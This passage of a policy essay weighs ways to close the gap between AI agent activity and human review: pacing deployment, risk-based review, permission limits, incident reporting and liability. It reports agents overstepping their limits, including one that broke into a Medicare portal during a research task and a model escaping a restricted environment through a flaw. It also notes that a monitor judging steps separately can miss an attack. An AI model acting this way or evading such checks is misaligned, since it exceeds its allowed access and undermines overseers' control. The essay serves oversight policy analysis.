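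The dates of OpenAI's incidents are more informative than the number of cases, because they show how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed even at a company with large resources and full records. The length of the list doesn't prove that OpenAI's agents behave worse than others, since a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

### Proposals for closing the gap

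One proposal is to pace deployment so that the number of agents grows no faster than the ability to check them. Unlike the other proposals, it reduces the amount of activity that needs checking. OpenAI has said that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Pacing means agents do less useful work, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Open models that anyone can run make an agreement among a few large developers less effective.

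Pacing also helps little unless developers use the extra time well. If the number of agents stopped growing for a year while the number of reviewers grew by 20%, people could check a 20% larger share of the agents' work. Once the number of agents began growing at its old rate again, that gain would disappear in about seven weeks. A pause that produced a much better monitor would help far more than one used to hire reviewers.

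When review is scaled to risk, people focus on the actions that could do the most harm. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents were irreversible. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour and a person spends a minute checking each irreversible one. Checking would then average 48 seconds per hour instead of three minutes, which cuts the number of reviewers needed by a factor of 3.75. That offsets only about one year of the growth gap in the first case above.

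The approach depends on recognising risk in advance. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing research on medical spending, a task most people would have rated harmless. Each step in an attack can also look ordinary to a monitor that judges it separately. Still, people who can't check everything have to rank by risk somehow, and a poor ranking is likely to work better than tired users approving every request. Anthropic argues against laws that require human approval of every action, because they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its figures on user behaviour support it.

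Restricting an agent's permissions reduces the need for review. An agent that can read files but not send or delete them needs much less review, and the restriction works even if monitoring fails. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. A company could therefore use a very capable model in a narrow role.

Tight limits, however, make agents less useful and take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools from the rest of a computer, as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users often avoid this work, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. The Hugging Face breach also shows that a capable model can escape a restricted environment if the restrictions contain a flaw. Companies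 should therefore test permission limits as thoroughly as they test monitors.

Incident reporting would help others prevent a repeat. If OpenAI had published the early warning signs from its test environments, other developers could have checked their own environments for similar flaws. Reporting deadlines would also have shortened the month between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach and its email. The Australian government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, and the breach strengthened its case for doing so. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what information companies should keep for investigators, since a report is of little use if nobody can reconstruct what the agent did.

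Reporting rules can't make anyone discover an incident sooner, and they may discourage companies from looking for incidents they would then have to disclose. People also have to read the reports. Xu and colleagues note that the open-source project cURL stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because AI-written reports of little value were taking up too much of its maintainers' time. A government office that received every minor incident might miss some reports, just as OpenAI's email went unseen. Short deadlines for serious cases and periodic summaries for the rest would be more practical.

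Liability would make companies pay for harm that their agents cause. One advantage is that no regulator needs to decide how many minutes of checking an agent-hour requires. A company that expects to pay for missed errors has reason to weigh the cost of more review against the damage it prevents, and an insurer might charge less if the company can show that its monitors work.

The incentive is weakest for some of the most worrying cases. The Medicare breach caused patients no known loss, so a rule based on damages might have cost OpenAI very little. An agent could also cause more harm than its owner can afford to pay for. Courts may find it hard to divide responsibility among the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the customer who gave it broad permissions. They also take years to settle such questions, and the gap between agents and reviewers could widen almost fourfold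 in a single year.
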